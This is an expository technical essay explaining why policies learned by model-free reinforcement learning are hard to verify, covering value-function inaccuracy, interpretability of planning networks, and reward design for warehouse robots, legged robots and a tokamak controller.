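# Why Policies Learned by Reinforcement Learning Are Hard to Verify

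## What model-free reinforcement learning produces and what verifying it means

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. After each action the program receives a number, called the reward, and over many attempts it comes to favor actions that bring a higher total. Nobody needs to show it the correct action, which makes the method attractive for machines whose surroundings are hard to describe in advance, such as road vehicles, factory robots and power grids. Before putting such a machine into service, the people responsible for it want to show that it will meet their requirements, for instance that a robot never hits anyone. Engineers call this verification. Policies learned through reinforcement learning are hard to verify, and the reasons start with what the learning process produces.

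### The decision problem

Take a robot that carries bins from the shelves of a warehouse to a packing station. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the usual mathematical setting for such a task, the Markov decision process, as a list of five things:

- A set of states. A state is everything about the robot and its surroundings that bears on what happens next, such as its position and speed, its battery charge, whether it holds a bin, and where the people are.
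- A set of actions, here the speeds that the controller can command for the left and right wheels.
- Transition probabilities, written p(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. A wheel may slip on a dusty floor, so the same command does not always end in the same place.
- A reward function, R(s, a), which gives the learner a number at each step. The designers of this robot might choose +1 for a delivered bin, −5 for a collision and 0 for everything else.
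- A discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the robot got there.

A policy is the rule that maps what the robot observes to the action it takes. In current work it is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes in sensor readings and outputs wheel speeds. A policy can pick one fixed action for each observation or assign probabilities to several. Real robots seldom observe the whole state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of a camera image of a door, which could come from many places in a building, each of which calls for a different action. The policy may therefore need to take in past observations as well as the latest one.

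Training aims at a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones discounted. The value function gives the return that a policy will collect on average from a given state:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and E is the average over everything random, including slipping wheels, wandering people and any randomness in the policy. The robot starts in state s and follows the same policy throughout, so each policy has its own value function.

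An action that earns no immediate reward can still lead to a state with a high value. If a pallet blocks the aisle, turning away from the packing station earns nothing at that moment, but the next state has a high value because a delivery will follow. The action-value function Q(s, a) gives the expected return when the robot takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards.

The discount factor keeps the sum finite and also makes earlier rewards count for more. With γ = 0.99, Murphy calculates, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the quicker route scores higher. The factor also sets a rough horizon beyond which rewards count for little. For a controller that acts ten times a second, γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of about two seconds. A collision ten seconds away would then count for less than 1% of its full penalty,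 which is one reason designers tend to pick values close to 1.

### One cycle of learning, and what remains

A model-free method is not given the transition probabilities and does not estimate them. It learns only from what happened when the robot acted. Many popular model-free methods are actor-critic methods, which train a policy (the actor) alongside an estimate of that policy's value function (the critic).

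Each cycle begins with a batch of runs, called rollouts, in which the current policy drives the robot in a simulator or on a real floor. At every step, the program records the state, the action, the reward and the next state. The policy needs some randomness at this stage. If it always turned left at a certain junction, the program would never record what happens when the robot turns right.

The program then uses these records to improve its value estimates. One way is to wait until a run is over and average the returns that followed each visit to a state, which is Monte Carlo estimation. Temporal-difference learning does not wait. It compares the estimate for a state with the reward that the robot has just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, and closes part of the gap:

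V(s) ← V(s) + α[ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The step size α controls how far each update moves an estimate toward its target. Suppose the estimate at the entrance to an aisle is 0.50. The robot drives in, receives no reward, and reaches a position with an estimate of 0.60. With γ = 0.99, the new target for the entrance is 0.594, and with α = 0.1, the estimate rises from 0.50 to about 0.509. When a neural network represents the value function, the program adjusts the weights to move the estimate toward the target, which also changes the estimates for other states, including some the robot has never visited.

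Finally, the program updates the policy's weights, making an action more probable in similar situations if it turned out better than the value estimate, and less probable if it turned out worse. The program then starts again with the new policy and has to make new value estimates for it.

The learned results of training are a policy, stored as a file of network weights, and usually some estimate of value. Murphy's comparison of popular algorithms shows that the details vary by method. REINFORCE learns only a policy, soft actor-critic learns a policy and an action-value function, and Q-learning learns only an action-value function, so its policy is to take whichever action has the highest estimate. None of these algorithms learns the transition probabilities. The engineers may also have logs of the rollouts or a simulator, but people built the simulator before training began, and training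 does not establish whether it matches the real warehouse.

Model-based reinforcement learning, by contrast, produces a model of the environment as well as a policy. The program uses its data to estimate the transition probabilities and the reward function, then computes a policy from those estimates, often alternating between the two steps. An engineer can use the model to predict, for example, where a fully loaded robot will stop if it brakes at two metres per second. The prediction may be wrong because the model is based on limited data, but it describes what happens in the physical world. The value function from a model-free method gives an expected total reward and does not predict the next state.

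### What verification requires

Formal methods is the field of computer science that tries to prove mathematically that systems behave as specified. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes its typical procedure, in which a program called a verifier takes a model of the system, a model of the environment, and the property to verify. The verifier outputs yes or no, depending on whether the system has the property in that environment. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that breaks the property.

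For the warehouse robot, the system is the policy network and the motors and brakes that carry out its commands. The environment is the floor, the shelves, the people, and the noise in the sensors. The property is a requirement, which the engineers have to word so that anyone could judge whether the system meets it. They could use "The robot never exceeds 0.3 metres per second within one metre of a person", but "The robot drives considerately" is too vague to judge.

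A verifier's "yes" holds only under the assumptions of the environment model. According to *Trustworthy AI* (2020), the written description of the environment makes those assumptions explicit. If the description limits people to a walking speed of 1.5 metres per second, the proof does not cover someone who runs. *Sciduction* (2012), a position paper on verification, says that people usually write these descriptions by hand and that verifiers can miss bugs when the description is wrong.

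The traditional precaution is to over-approximate, letting the environment model include more behaviour than can really occur so that proofs are conservative. This works well for circuits and device drivers. Seshia and colleagues doubt that it works for a car in rush-hour traffic, where it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables, and where a very permissive model would produce too many spurious failures to be useful. A warehouse falls between these cases because its floor plan is known but the people in it are less predictable.

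Model-free training supplies the policy, which is the main part of the system. Someone has to supply the environment model and the requirement separately.

### Single steps and whole runs

Some useful properties can be verified without a model of how the environment responds. A single-step property is a claim about which action a policy picks for a given set of inputs, regardless of what happens next. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle directly ahead. The robot has a laser range sensor and can choose forward, left or right. The property is that the policy's network scores left or right above forward for every sensor reading within a fixed margin of the expected one. A verifier needs only the network and the set of readings to check this.

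A closed-loop property is a claim about the whole course of behaviour as the policy and its environment act on each other. Marzari and colleagues give the example that, from every starting state in a certain set, the same robot never reaches a collision state. To check this, the verifier has to work out where each action takes the robot, what the sensors will read there, and what the network does with that reading, for as long as the robot runs. This requires a description of how the environment responds.

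A policy can pass every single-step check its designers thought of and still fail over a long run, because small errors compound. The warehouse robot might correctly avoid driving forward into an obstacle, turn left instead, and hit a shelf with its rear corner. Or it might keep turning left and then right in front of the obstacle forever, avoiding a collision but never delivering a bin.

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises the aircraft when to turn. Its design relied on a very large lookup table, and engineers proposed a neural network as a compressed substitute. The network became a popular test case among researchers who build network verifiers. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that most of this research examined the network on its own, although whether the system avoids collisions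 depends on the closed loop of network and aircraft. They analysed that loop and found situations in which the aircraft collide. The network belonged to an early prototype and imitated a table rather than coming from model-free reinforcement learning. Still, a large body of research on the network alone had left open whether the system prevents collisions.

### Proof and statistical evidence

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) uses "verification" for any method that gives people high confidence that a system will stay within formally stated limits. That confidence can come from sampling as well as from proof.

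A proof covers every case that the requirement names. For the robot facing an obstacle, it would cover all of the infinitely many sensor readings within the margin without testing each one. The proof can be trusted only if the verifier is sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved. A sound verifier can still fail to prove a true property, because many save time by computing outer bounds on what the network can output. If the bounds are so loose that they include a forward command the network would never give, the verifier cannot rule that command out.

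Statistical evidence can put a limit on how often a policy is likely to fail. Suppose the engineers run the robot 300 times from randomly chosen starting positions and it delivers its bin every time. If the true failure rate were 1% or higher, 300 successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, so the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. This figure applies only to starting positions and surroundings like the ones they sampled. It is good evidence for a requirement such as "deliver the bin with a probability of at least 0.95", but weak evidence for "never hit a person", because a robot that makes thousands of trips a day could meet a one-in-ten-thousand failure within a week.

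Engineers can in principle seek a proof or a statistical estimate for both single-step and closed-loop properties, but the tools for single-step properties are much more developed. Marzari and colleagues call single-step verification the most mature class of methods, and only three entries in their table of verification tools and methods deal with more than one step.

### The claim of Neary and colleagues

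Neary, Verginis and colleagues (2021) argue in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* that many model-free algorithms are opaque to anyone who wants to verify them because they output only the learned policy and its estimated value function. They consider the problem worst for end-to-end policies, in which one network learns the whole task from observation to action with no separately specified parts. Engineering applications add to the problem, they say, because they often need large observation and action spaces and complicated reward functions. Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023) repeat the argument in an extended version, *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, and apply their method to machines that observe only part of their surroundings.

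Both papers use the claim as motivation and do not test it experimentally. The part about outputs is right for the common algorithms. Calling the result "opaque" is more debatable, since an engineer can inspect every weight in the network, and people who build network verifiers start from that access. Researchers have responded to the difficulty in five main ways: verifying the trained network as it stands; training controllers together with mathematical certificates that a computer can check; dividing the task into parts with their own specifications, as Neary and colleagues propose; stating requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for claims about what happens over time, instead of using hand-made rewards; and testing policies statistically while adding run-time guards that block unsafe actions.

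## Why a trained policy and its value function are hard to check

Neary and colleagues give only a brief reason for calling trained policies opaque. A fuller argument requires explaining why reading the weights is not enough to check a policy, and why the value function does not fill the gap.

### Why reading the policy is not enough

In a hand-written controller for the warehouse robot, an engineer could find and check the line of code that limits the speed near people, but a neural network has no such line. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), van Hasselt, Guez and Silver trained a network with about 1.5 million weights to play Atari video games, and many current networks are far larger. Training adjusts the weights to raise the total reward and leaves no record of what each one is for. A single weight does not have a fixed meaning either. If someone swapped two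 units in the same layer along with all their connections, many numbers in the file would change places, but the robot would behave exactly as before.

Behaviour that looks right can also have the wrong cause. Suppose the robot always slowed down near people during training, but nearly all of those people were at the packing station. The network may be responding to the people or to the station. Nobody can tell which by reading the weights, and the difference matters only when someone steps into an aisle.

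A policy is also hard to check because it affects its own future inputs. Engineers can reuse one set of test images for an image classifier because its answer about one photograph doesn't affect the next photograph. A robot's action, however, helps determine what its sensors will read a moment later, so its policy has no fixed distribution of inputs, a point Marzari and colleagues stress. Engineers can learn little about a new policy that cuts corners from the logs of one that kept to the middle of the aisle, because the new policy will take the robot to places the old one never reached. To choose test inputs, engineers need to know where the policy will take the robot, which is a large part of what they are testing to find out.

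Small errors can also grow over a long run. Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, describe this with a measure from the study of chaotic systems, the Lyapunov exponent λ. If two runs start a tiny distance d apart, the distance between them after t steps is roughly

d × e^(λt)

Differences shrink toward zero when λ is negative, as they do for a robot that steers back to the middle of the aisle after every slip, and grow when λ is positive. With λ = 0.05 per step, a difference of one millimetre becomes about 15 centimetres after 100 steps, or ten seconds for a controller that acts ten times a second. Wang and colleagues write that the exponent is typically positive in many continuous-control tasks, such as making a simulated robot walk.

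The same sensitivity applies to changes in the policy itself. Under certain smoothness assumptions, a change of size δ in the weights changes the expected return by at most a constant times δ^α, where α = −ln γ / λ and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.05, α is about 0.2, so making the change a thousand times smaller lowers this bound only about fourfold. The real effect may be much smaller, but an engineer who retrains a policy slightly cannot assume that the old test results still apply.

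Policies that take in past observations are often recurrent networks, which carry a set of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. The network's action depends on both the hidden state and the current observation, so even a check of a single step has to cover the possible hidden states as well as a range of sensor readings.

Marzari and colleagues define verifying a recurrent policy as checking whether any hidden state that a real history could produce would, together with the current observation, lead to an unsafe action. The hard part is working out which hidden states those are. If the verifier allows too many, it reports failures that can never happen. If it follows the network for only a few steps, it misses the effects of longer histories. Some methods reduce the hidden state to a finite number of cases, and others assume the engineer knows how the environment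 responds. Marzari and colleagues warn that the number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden state or the length of the run, and an exact answer would be infeasible to compute for large networks in any case.

Any controller affects what the robot encounters next, and its errors can grow. But engineers often derive a hand-written controller from a model of how the machine moves, and they can use the same model to argue that errors will shrink. Model-free training does not produce such a model.

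### Two policies with the same value

The value function is of limited help in checking a policy because it gives only the average return, and very different kinds of behaviour can have the same average.

Suppose a robot earns +30 for reaching its goal, −1 for each step and −50 for a collision. A collision ends the run, so the robot does not go on to collect the +30, and there is no discounting. Policy A takes a short route past a busy doorway. Each run lasts 8 steps, and 5% of runs end in a collision at the last step. Policy B goes the long way round, takes 12 steps and never collides. Their values at the starting state are:

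Policy A: 0.95 × (30 − 8) + 0.05 × (−50 − 8) = 20.9 − 2.9 = 18

Policy B: 30 − 12 = 18

Training that maximises total reward does not favour B over A. A larger collision penalty would change that, although choosing penalties has its own problems. An engineer who requires a collision rate below 1% has to reject A and accept B, but the number 18 does not help to tell them apart, even if the value estimates are perfect.

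The values further along the route are of limited help because they don't show why a policy loses points. One step before the goal, policy A has a value of 25 and policy B has a value of 29. Policy A therefore loses four more points on average, which could come from a 5% chance of a collision or from a harmless delay of four steps.

Some algorithms estimate more than the average return. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, lists risky behaviour hidden by an average return as a symptom to look for. It also describes distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates how likely each possible return is. For policy A, a correct estimate would show a 95% chance of 22 and a 5% chance of −58. This is an improvement, because the engineer can see that something occasionally goes badly wrong. But the engineer still can't tell what goes wrong, because a robot that wanders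 for 88 steps and then reaches its goal also gets a return of −58.

The designers could instead choose rewards that make the value function measure safety directly. If a run earns 1 for ending without a collision and 0 otherwise, again with no discounting, the value of a state is the probability that a run from there ends without a collision. Engineers could compare that probability with a requirement, but it would apply only to the simulator or floor where the robot collected its data, and it would be useful only if the learned estimate were accurate.

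### How accurate learned value functions are

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) tested how accurate such estimates are in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*. They trained simulated robots to hop and walk using two popular actor-critic algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), in which a value network serves as the critic. They then compared the value network's estimates, for states it had not trained on, with the target it was trained to match and with the return the policy went on to collect.

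The value network's estimates were close to the training target but differed from the true value by about 50%, probably because the target is partly made of the network's own earlier estimates, as in temporal-difference learning. A network can therefore match its target while both are wrong. On the states used for training, the estimates were close to both the target and the true value, so an engineer who checked the network only against the training logs would have found little wrong with it.

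These inaccurate networks were still useful. They made the policy updates less noisy during training, and robots trained without one earned almost ten times less reward. Ilyas and colleagues also fitted a much more accurate value function to five million recorded steps from the current policy, and it reduced the noise considerably more. A policy can therefore perform well even when its value estimates are poor, so a verifier can't treat good performance as evidence that the estimates are right. The experiments used small networks and a few simulated tasks, so the 50% figure may not hold for other systems.

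Other researchers have studied a more specific error, the tendency of some algorithms to overestimate values. Q-learning updates its estimate for one state using the highest action-value estimate in the next state. Suppose four actions are each truly worth 10 and the estimates are 9, 10, 10 and 11. The estimates are right on average, but Q-learning uses the 11. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that if a state has m equally good actions, and the errors in their estimates average zero but have a mean square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). The typical error can be larger. With ten equally good actions and independent errors spread evenly between −1 and +1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.82 on average. The next update then passes that error back to earlier states.

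Van Hasselt and colleagues tested for overestimation in practice by comparing the value estimates of DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a deep network, with the returns its best policies actually collected in Atari games. The estimates were consistently too high, sometimes vastly. In two games with extreme overestimation, scores fell when the overestimation began.

Actor-critic methods have the same problem. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, studied DDPG, a widely used algorithm, on simulated hopping and walking. Its value estimates, averaged over 10,000 states, were clearly higher than the average return from 1,000 runs. The researchers point to a feedback loop in which the critic overrates a bad action, the policy update makes that action more likely, and the error remains. Small errors also add up. If each update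 leaves an error of the same size and sign, the total can grow to 100 times that size with a discount factor of 0.99.

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy is to train two critics and use the lower estimate. This can make the estimates too low, which they consider far preferable to overestimates, because the policy tends to avoid actions with low estimates and so the error does not spread in the same way. This is sensible for training, but an engineer who reads the value function as a forecast may get estimates that are too low by design.

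Overestimation has proved hard to remove. Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed Double DQN, which chooses an action with one network and evaluates it with an older copy. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games, partly because the two networks are so similar. Their method, which trains two action-value functions on different samples of the data, reduced overestimation in 42 of the games and improved performance in 47. Making the two functions more separate reduced overestimation further, and sometimes led to underestimation, but did not always improve performance. The algorithm with the best scores may therefore not have the most accurate values.

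Wang and colleagues modified a simple policy-gradient algorithm to give the value network more updates for each policy update. With 50 or more, the gap between estimated and actual returns shrank until it fluctuated around zero, and the algorithm matched or beat PPO on five simulated robots. Large errors like those that Ilyas and colleagues found are therefore not inevitable. However, Wang and colleagues measured the gap only in the states where runs begin, so the estimates could still be poor in later states, such as when someone steps in front of a robot. They also kept the sign of each error, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel out.

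Language models allow a more detailed check. When developers use reinforcement learning to train a model on mathematics problems, the state is the text written so far, and the value is usually the probability that the finished answer will be correct. Researchers can return to any point in an answer, have the model complete it many times, and count how many of the finished answers are correct. Doing the same with a physical robot would require returning it to exactly the same situation hundreds of times.

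*VinePPO* (2024) reports such a check with 256 completions at each step. The value network was less accurate on the later steps of an answer, perhaps because early steps resemble the training data and later ones are more varied. *Privy to the Foil* (2026) also found that PPO's errors generally grow as an answer gets longer. At the last position tested, PPO's critic ranked two partial answers correctly 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When picking the best of several, it scored about 15% on a scale where guessing scores zero. A modified critic scored about 94% and 50% on the same two tests. According to *Hista and Numca* (2026), PPO's critic was not measurably better on unseen data than averaging the rewards of a group of answers.

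Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, offer an explanation. They found that the true chance of success often changes sharply partway through an answer while the critic's estimates stay nearly flat. In their experiments the reward comes only at the end, so every step of an answer has the same training target R, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If v is the estimate at a step, the average error over the answer splits into two parts:

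average of (v − R)² = (average v − R)² + variance of v

The second part is smallest when all the estimates in an answer are equal, so training pushes them together. With enough varied data and a flexible enough network, the estimates should still approach the true values, but in practice much of the flatness remained. Li and colleagues also attribute the flatness to the overlap between neighbouring steps, which share nearly all their text and so produce nearly the same updates.

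Li and colleagues saw the same pattern in FrozenLake, a small game in which a player crosses a slippery grid with holes in it. Here the value of a square is the probability of reaching the goal from it, which would be useful to a verification engineer. As they enlarged the grid without changing the training settings, the estimates became smoother and less accurate. This kind of error is a concern for safety because the true value is likely to drop most sharply beside a hole.

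Their partial fix for language models is to train the critic on only a few widely spaced points in each answer. This reduced the squared error by 36% at 30% of the way through an answer, by 11% at 60% and by 21% at 90%. Better training can improve value estimates, but even exact estimates would not distinguish policies A and B, because their values are equal.

### What researchers have found inside trained policies

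The other reply to the opacity argument is that people can learn how a network produces its outputs, which is the aim of interpretability research. The field's most detailed results on model-free policies come from the puzzle game Sokoban. In the standard version, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and the player has to plan ahead.

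Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a recurrent network that had learned the game over 250 million steps. Its memory includes 96 numbers for each square of the 8×8 grid, or 6,144 in all. The researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. One probe predicted whether the player would later step onto a given square, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the player would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Both did far better than similar classifiers given only the board, so the network's memory held information about future moves that was hard to read from the board.

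Together, the predictions for all the squares formed routes from boxes to targets. The researchers could watch these routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and change when a wall blocked the way. When they made the player wait five steps before moving, the routes matched its later moves more closely.

A probe might pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also tested whether changing the network's memory changed the player's moves. They built levels with a short route and a longer one, then altered the memory so that it marked the short route as one the player would never take and pointed towards the longer one. The change succeeded if the player solved the level by the longer route. In levels with two walking routes, it succeeded in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer of the network they changed. In levels with two ways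 to push a box, it succeeded in 56% to 81%. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 28% to 34% of the walking levels and 4% to 32% of the box levels. This is strong evidence that the stored routes help determine the player's moves.

Studies of similar networks have reached similar conclusions. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a stored plan that predicts moves about 50 steps ahead. They also found that the player sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives the network more computing time, and that training rewards this habit. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced part of the planning process to particular groups of weights. Some of these encode how each move changes a position, which amounts to part of a model of the game. A network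 trained by a model-free algorithm can therefore contain some knowledge of how its environment responds.

These studies count against the strongest form of the opacity argument, that nobody can learn anything useful from the weights, but they do not yet provide a guarantee. The routes that Bush and colleagues read from the network often had flaws, such as a missing move. Even in the best layer, about one box-pushing intervention in five failed, so either the changes were too weak or other parts of the network also affected the moves. To prove that a robot never drives into a person, an engineer has to rule out every way the network could produce a command to do so, including ways nobody has explained yet. Rare failures can persist in very capable systems, as researchers showed by training opponents to beat top Go programs.

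Sokoban is also an easy game in which to look for planning, because the player sees the whole board, nothing happens by chance, and the network's memory is laid out in the same grid as the puzzle. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another game and in another type of network, but they leave open whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in any environment. Even if a network controlling a warehouse robot contains an easily read model of how the robot moves, that model might be wrong about how it moves on a wet floor.

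A readable plan could help before anyone has a full explanation. Engineers might use it to predict where a robot is heading and stop it early, or to suggest smaller claims about the network for a verifier to prove. They would first have to show that the robot carries out the plan the probe reads, in every situation where they mean to rely on it.

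## Why reward functions for engineering tasks become complicated

Neary and colleagues list complicated reward functions as one reason learned policies are hard to verify. The warehouse robot's reward has so far had only a few terms, for deliveries, steps and collisions. Rewards for real machines usually have more, and many of the extra terms do not correspond to anything the owner asked for.

### From requirements to a weighted sum

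A model-free algorithm needs a single number at each step, so designers have to combine everything they want into that number. Kroemer, Niekum and Konidaris (2020), in *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation*, write the reward for a task as a goal term minus a background cost, R = G − C. The cost is the same for every task the robot learns. For a robot that opens doors, G could reward an open door and C could charge for the effort of moving the arm. Both parts tend to grow as designers think of more things to encourage or discourage, and the result is usually a weighted sum:

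R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Each f measures one aspect of the robot's behaviour, and its weight w sets how much that aspect counts.

*Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) trains a four-legged robot to walk at whatever speed an operator commands. Its reward includes these eight terms:

| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Linear velocity | Closeness to the commanded speed, from 0 to 1 | 5.0 |
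| Angular velocity | Closeness to the commanded turning rate, from 0 to 1 | 5.0 |
| Foot air time | Time each foot spends in the air, minus 0.175 seconds | 5.0 |
| Air-time variance | Differences in air time between the feet | −1.0 |
| Action smoothness | Change in the command since the last step | −1.5 |
| Joint torque | Turning force at the joints | −0.0005 |
| Joint velocity | Speed of the joints | −0.015 |
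| Joint velocity limit | Number of joints at or above their maximum speed | −10.0 |

An operator would recognise the two velocity terms and the joint limit as requirements. An operator would not ask for feet that stay in the air for more than 0.175 seconds, yet that term has the same weight as following the commanded speed. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) explains that a similar term is meant to get the robot to step instead of shuffling its feet.

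The torque and smoothness terms are harder to classify. *FT-WBC* (2026), which trains a legged robot that has an arm, describes its versions of these terms as reducing large torques and encouraging smooth actions. They probably stand in for concerns about energy use and motor wear. But a penalty on torque does not specify how much torque is too much, so nobody can use it to judge whether the robot's torque is acceptable.

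The joint limit does specify how much is too much, but in the weighted sum, other terms can offset the penalty for reaching it. One joint at its limit for one step subtracts 10 from the reward, which is the most the two velocity terms can add in that step. If this happens once every 100 steps, the average penalty is 0.1 per step. Cutting the average speed error from 0.02 metres per second to zero adds about the same amount, since 5 × (1 − e^(−0.02)) ≈ 0.1. A policy that tracks its commands slightly better can therefore break the limit occasionally without lowering its total reward.

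The weights also vary between robots with much the same job, which is to move as the operator commands. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) weights linear velocity twice as heavily as turning rate for three four-legged robots (1.5 against 0.75), but half as heavily for a humanoid (1.0 against 2.0). The difference presumably reflects what made training work for each kind of robot.

### How much a collision should cost

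Choosing a weight is difficult even with very few terms. Suppose again that a robot earns +30 at its goal and −1 per step, and that a collision ends the run. It can take a shortcut of 10 steps, on which 0.1% of runs end in a collision at the last step, or a longer route of 12 steps, on which it never collides. If the penalty for a collision is P, the expected returns without discounting are:

Shortcut: 0.999 × (30 − 10) + 0.001 × (−P − 10) = 19.97 − 0.001P

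Longer route: 30 − 12 = 18

The shortcut wins until P passes 1,970. The penalty of 50 from the earlier example would leave it almost two points ahead.

The 1,970 figure is also specific to this shortcut. If the shortcut saved four steps instead of two, the penalty would have to exceed 3,970. If it saved two steps but caused a collision only once in 10,000 runs, the penalty would have to exceed 19,970. To choose P, designers would need to know which shortcuts exist and how risky each one is, which they rarely know before training.

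It may seem safest to choose an enormous penalty, but this can stop the robot from learning. Consider a beginner that takes 12 steps and collides in 10% of its runs. With a penalty of 1,970, its expected return is:

0.9 × (30 − 12) + 0.1 × (−1,970 − 12) = −182

A robot that stands still for a whole episode of 100 steps gets a total reward of −100. Training will therefore tend to favour standing still, which gives the robot no practice at avoiding collisions. Moving becomes worthwhile only once the collision rate falls below about 5.9%.

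Designers can work around this by rewarding the robot for getting closer to the goal, starting with a small penalty and raising it later, or penalizing standing still more heavily. Each of these adds a term or setting whose value they must also choose.

### Shaping rewards to help learning

Rewarding progress can also favor the wrong behavior. Suppose reaching the goal earns 30 and each step carries a penalty of 1. The designers then add +5 for every step toward the goal, with no extra penalty for moving away. A robot that goes straight to a goal 12 steps away scores 60 + 30 − 12 = 78. A robot that alternates between stepping forward and back for 100 steps never reaches the goal but scores 250 − 100 = 150.

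Potential-based shaping is a way to add such hints without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential. This could be minus the number of steps left to the goal. When the robot moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, a step toward the goal now earns +1 and a step away costs 1, so stepping back and forth earns nothing extra. Over a whole run of T steps, the intermediate potentials cancel out:

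F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹F_(T−1) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero wherever a run can end, the total is −Φ(s₀). Every run that starts 12 steps from the goal therefore gets 12 extra points, whatever the robot does. Adding the same amount to every policy's return doesn't change how the policies rank.

The requirement that the potential be zero when an episode ends is easy to overlook. If the robot collides three steps from the goal, its potential must rise from −3 to 0, which adds 3 to the reward for the collision step. A designer might reasonably find it absurd to reward a robot for crashing and remove that bonus. Here, removing it only makes the collision penalty slightly larger, but the mathematical guarantee no longer holds.

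Shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, so the beginner still earns a lower return than it would by standing still. If the time limit counts as an ending, the beginner's return rises from −182 to −170 and the return for standing still rises from −100 to −88. Shaping does give the robot feedback on every step, which can help it find a good policy sooner.

Shaping also changes the value function from V(s) to V(s) − Φ(s). Four steps from the goal, the new value is 4 points higher than the old one. An engineer who wants to use the new value to forecast the original reward has to subtract the shaping rewards first.

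Most terms in the walking robot's reward do not have this form. The bonus for foot air time adds to the reward for every long step and never subtracts that amount later, so it can change which way of walking scores highest.

### The reward for a tokamak controller

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine for nuclear fusion research that uses magnetic fields to hold a very hot gas called a plasma. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network in a simulator to control TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland. The network reads magnetic sensors and sets the voltages for 19 coils, 10,000 times a second.

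Some terms in its reward correspond directly to requirements. The plasma should carry a chosen electric current and have a chosen outline, and the researchers consider errors of up to 5 kiloamperes in the current and 2 centimetres in the outline reasonable. Other terms set targets for the plasma's height relative to its width, or for the positions of X-points, where the part of the magnetic field that shapes the plasma falls to zero.

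The researchers added other terms after seeing what the controllers did. When the reward had no term for keeping the currents in the two sets of central coils similar, the policy tended to use other coils to get the same effect, which put forces on the machine's structure. The researchers added a term to keep those two currents close together, and another to keep the coil currents away from zero, because the power supplies could get stuck there and this fault was hard to simulate.

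A run also ended early, with a large penalty, if the policy broke an operating limit, such as the maximum current in a coil, or entered a region that the simulator was known to model badly. The operating limits are requirements, while the penalty for entering a badly modelled region keeps the policy from learning to rely on the simulator's mistakes.

To combine the terms, Degrave and colleagues first turn each error into a score between 0 and 1. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, give the details. The designer chooses a "good" error, which scores 1, and a "bad" error, which scores 0.1. For an error x between or beyond these points, the score is

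score(x) = 2 / (1 + e^(2.94 (x − good) / (bad − good))), capped at 1

For the plasma's outline, the original settings were 0.5 centimetres for "good" and 5 centimetres for "bad". The curve is gradual to help the policy learn. A score of 1 within 2 centimetres and 0 beyond would match the requirement better, but an untrained policy whose errors were all large would always score 0 and get no indication of how to improve.

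The drawback is that the score has no threshold at 2 centimetres. A plasma whose error stays at 2 centimetres scores about 0.55, while one whose error alternates between 1 and 3 centimetres averages about 0.58, even though it breaks a 2-centimetre limit half the time.

The scores then have to become one number. Tracey and colleagues use a formula they call SmoothMax, which for scores x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ is

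Σ wᵢxᵢe^(αxᵢ) / Σ wᵢe^(αxᵢ)

With α = 0, the formula gives an ordinary weighted average. A strongly negative α brings the result close to the worst score, so a policy cannot make up for a bad outline with an excellent current. For example, equally weighted scores of 0.9 for current and 0.3 for outline average 0.6, but with α = −5 the formula gives 0.33.

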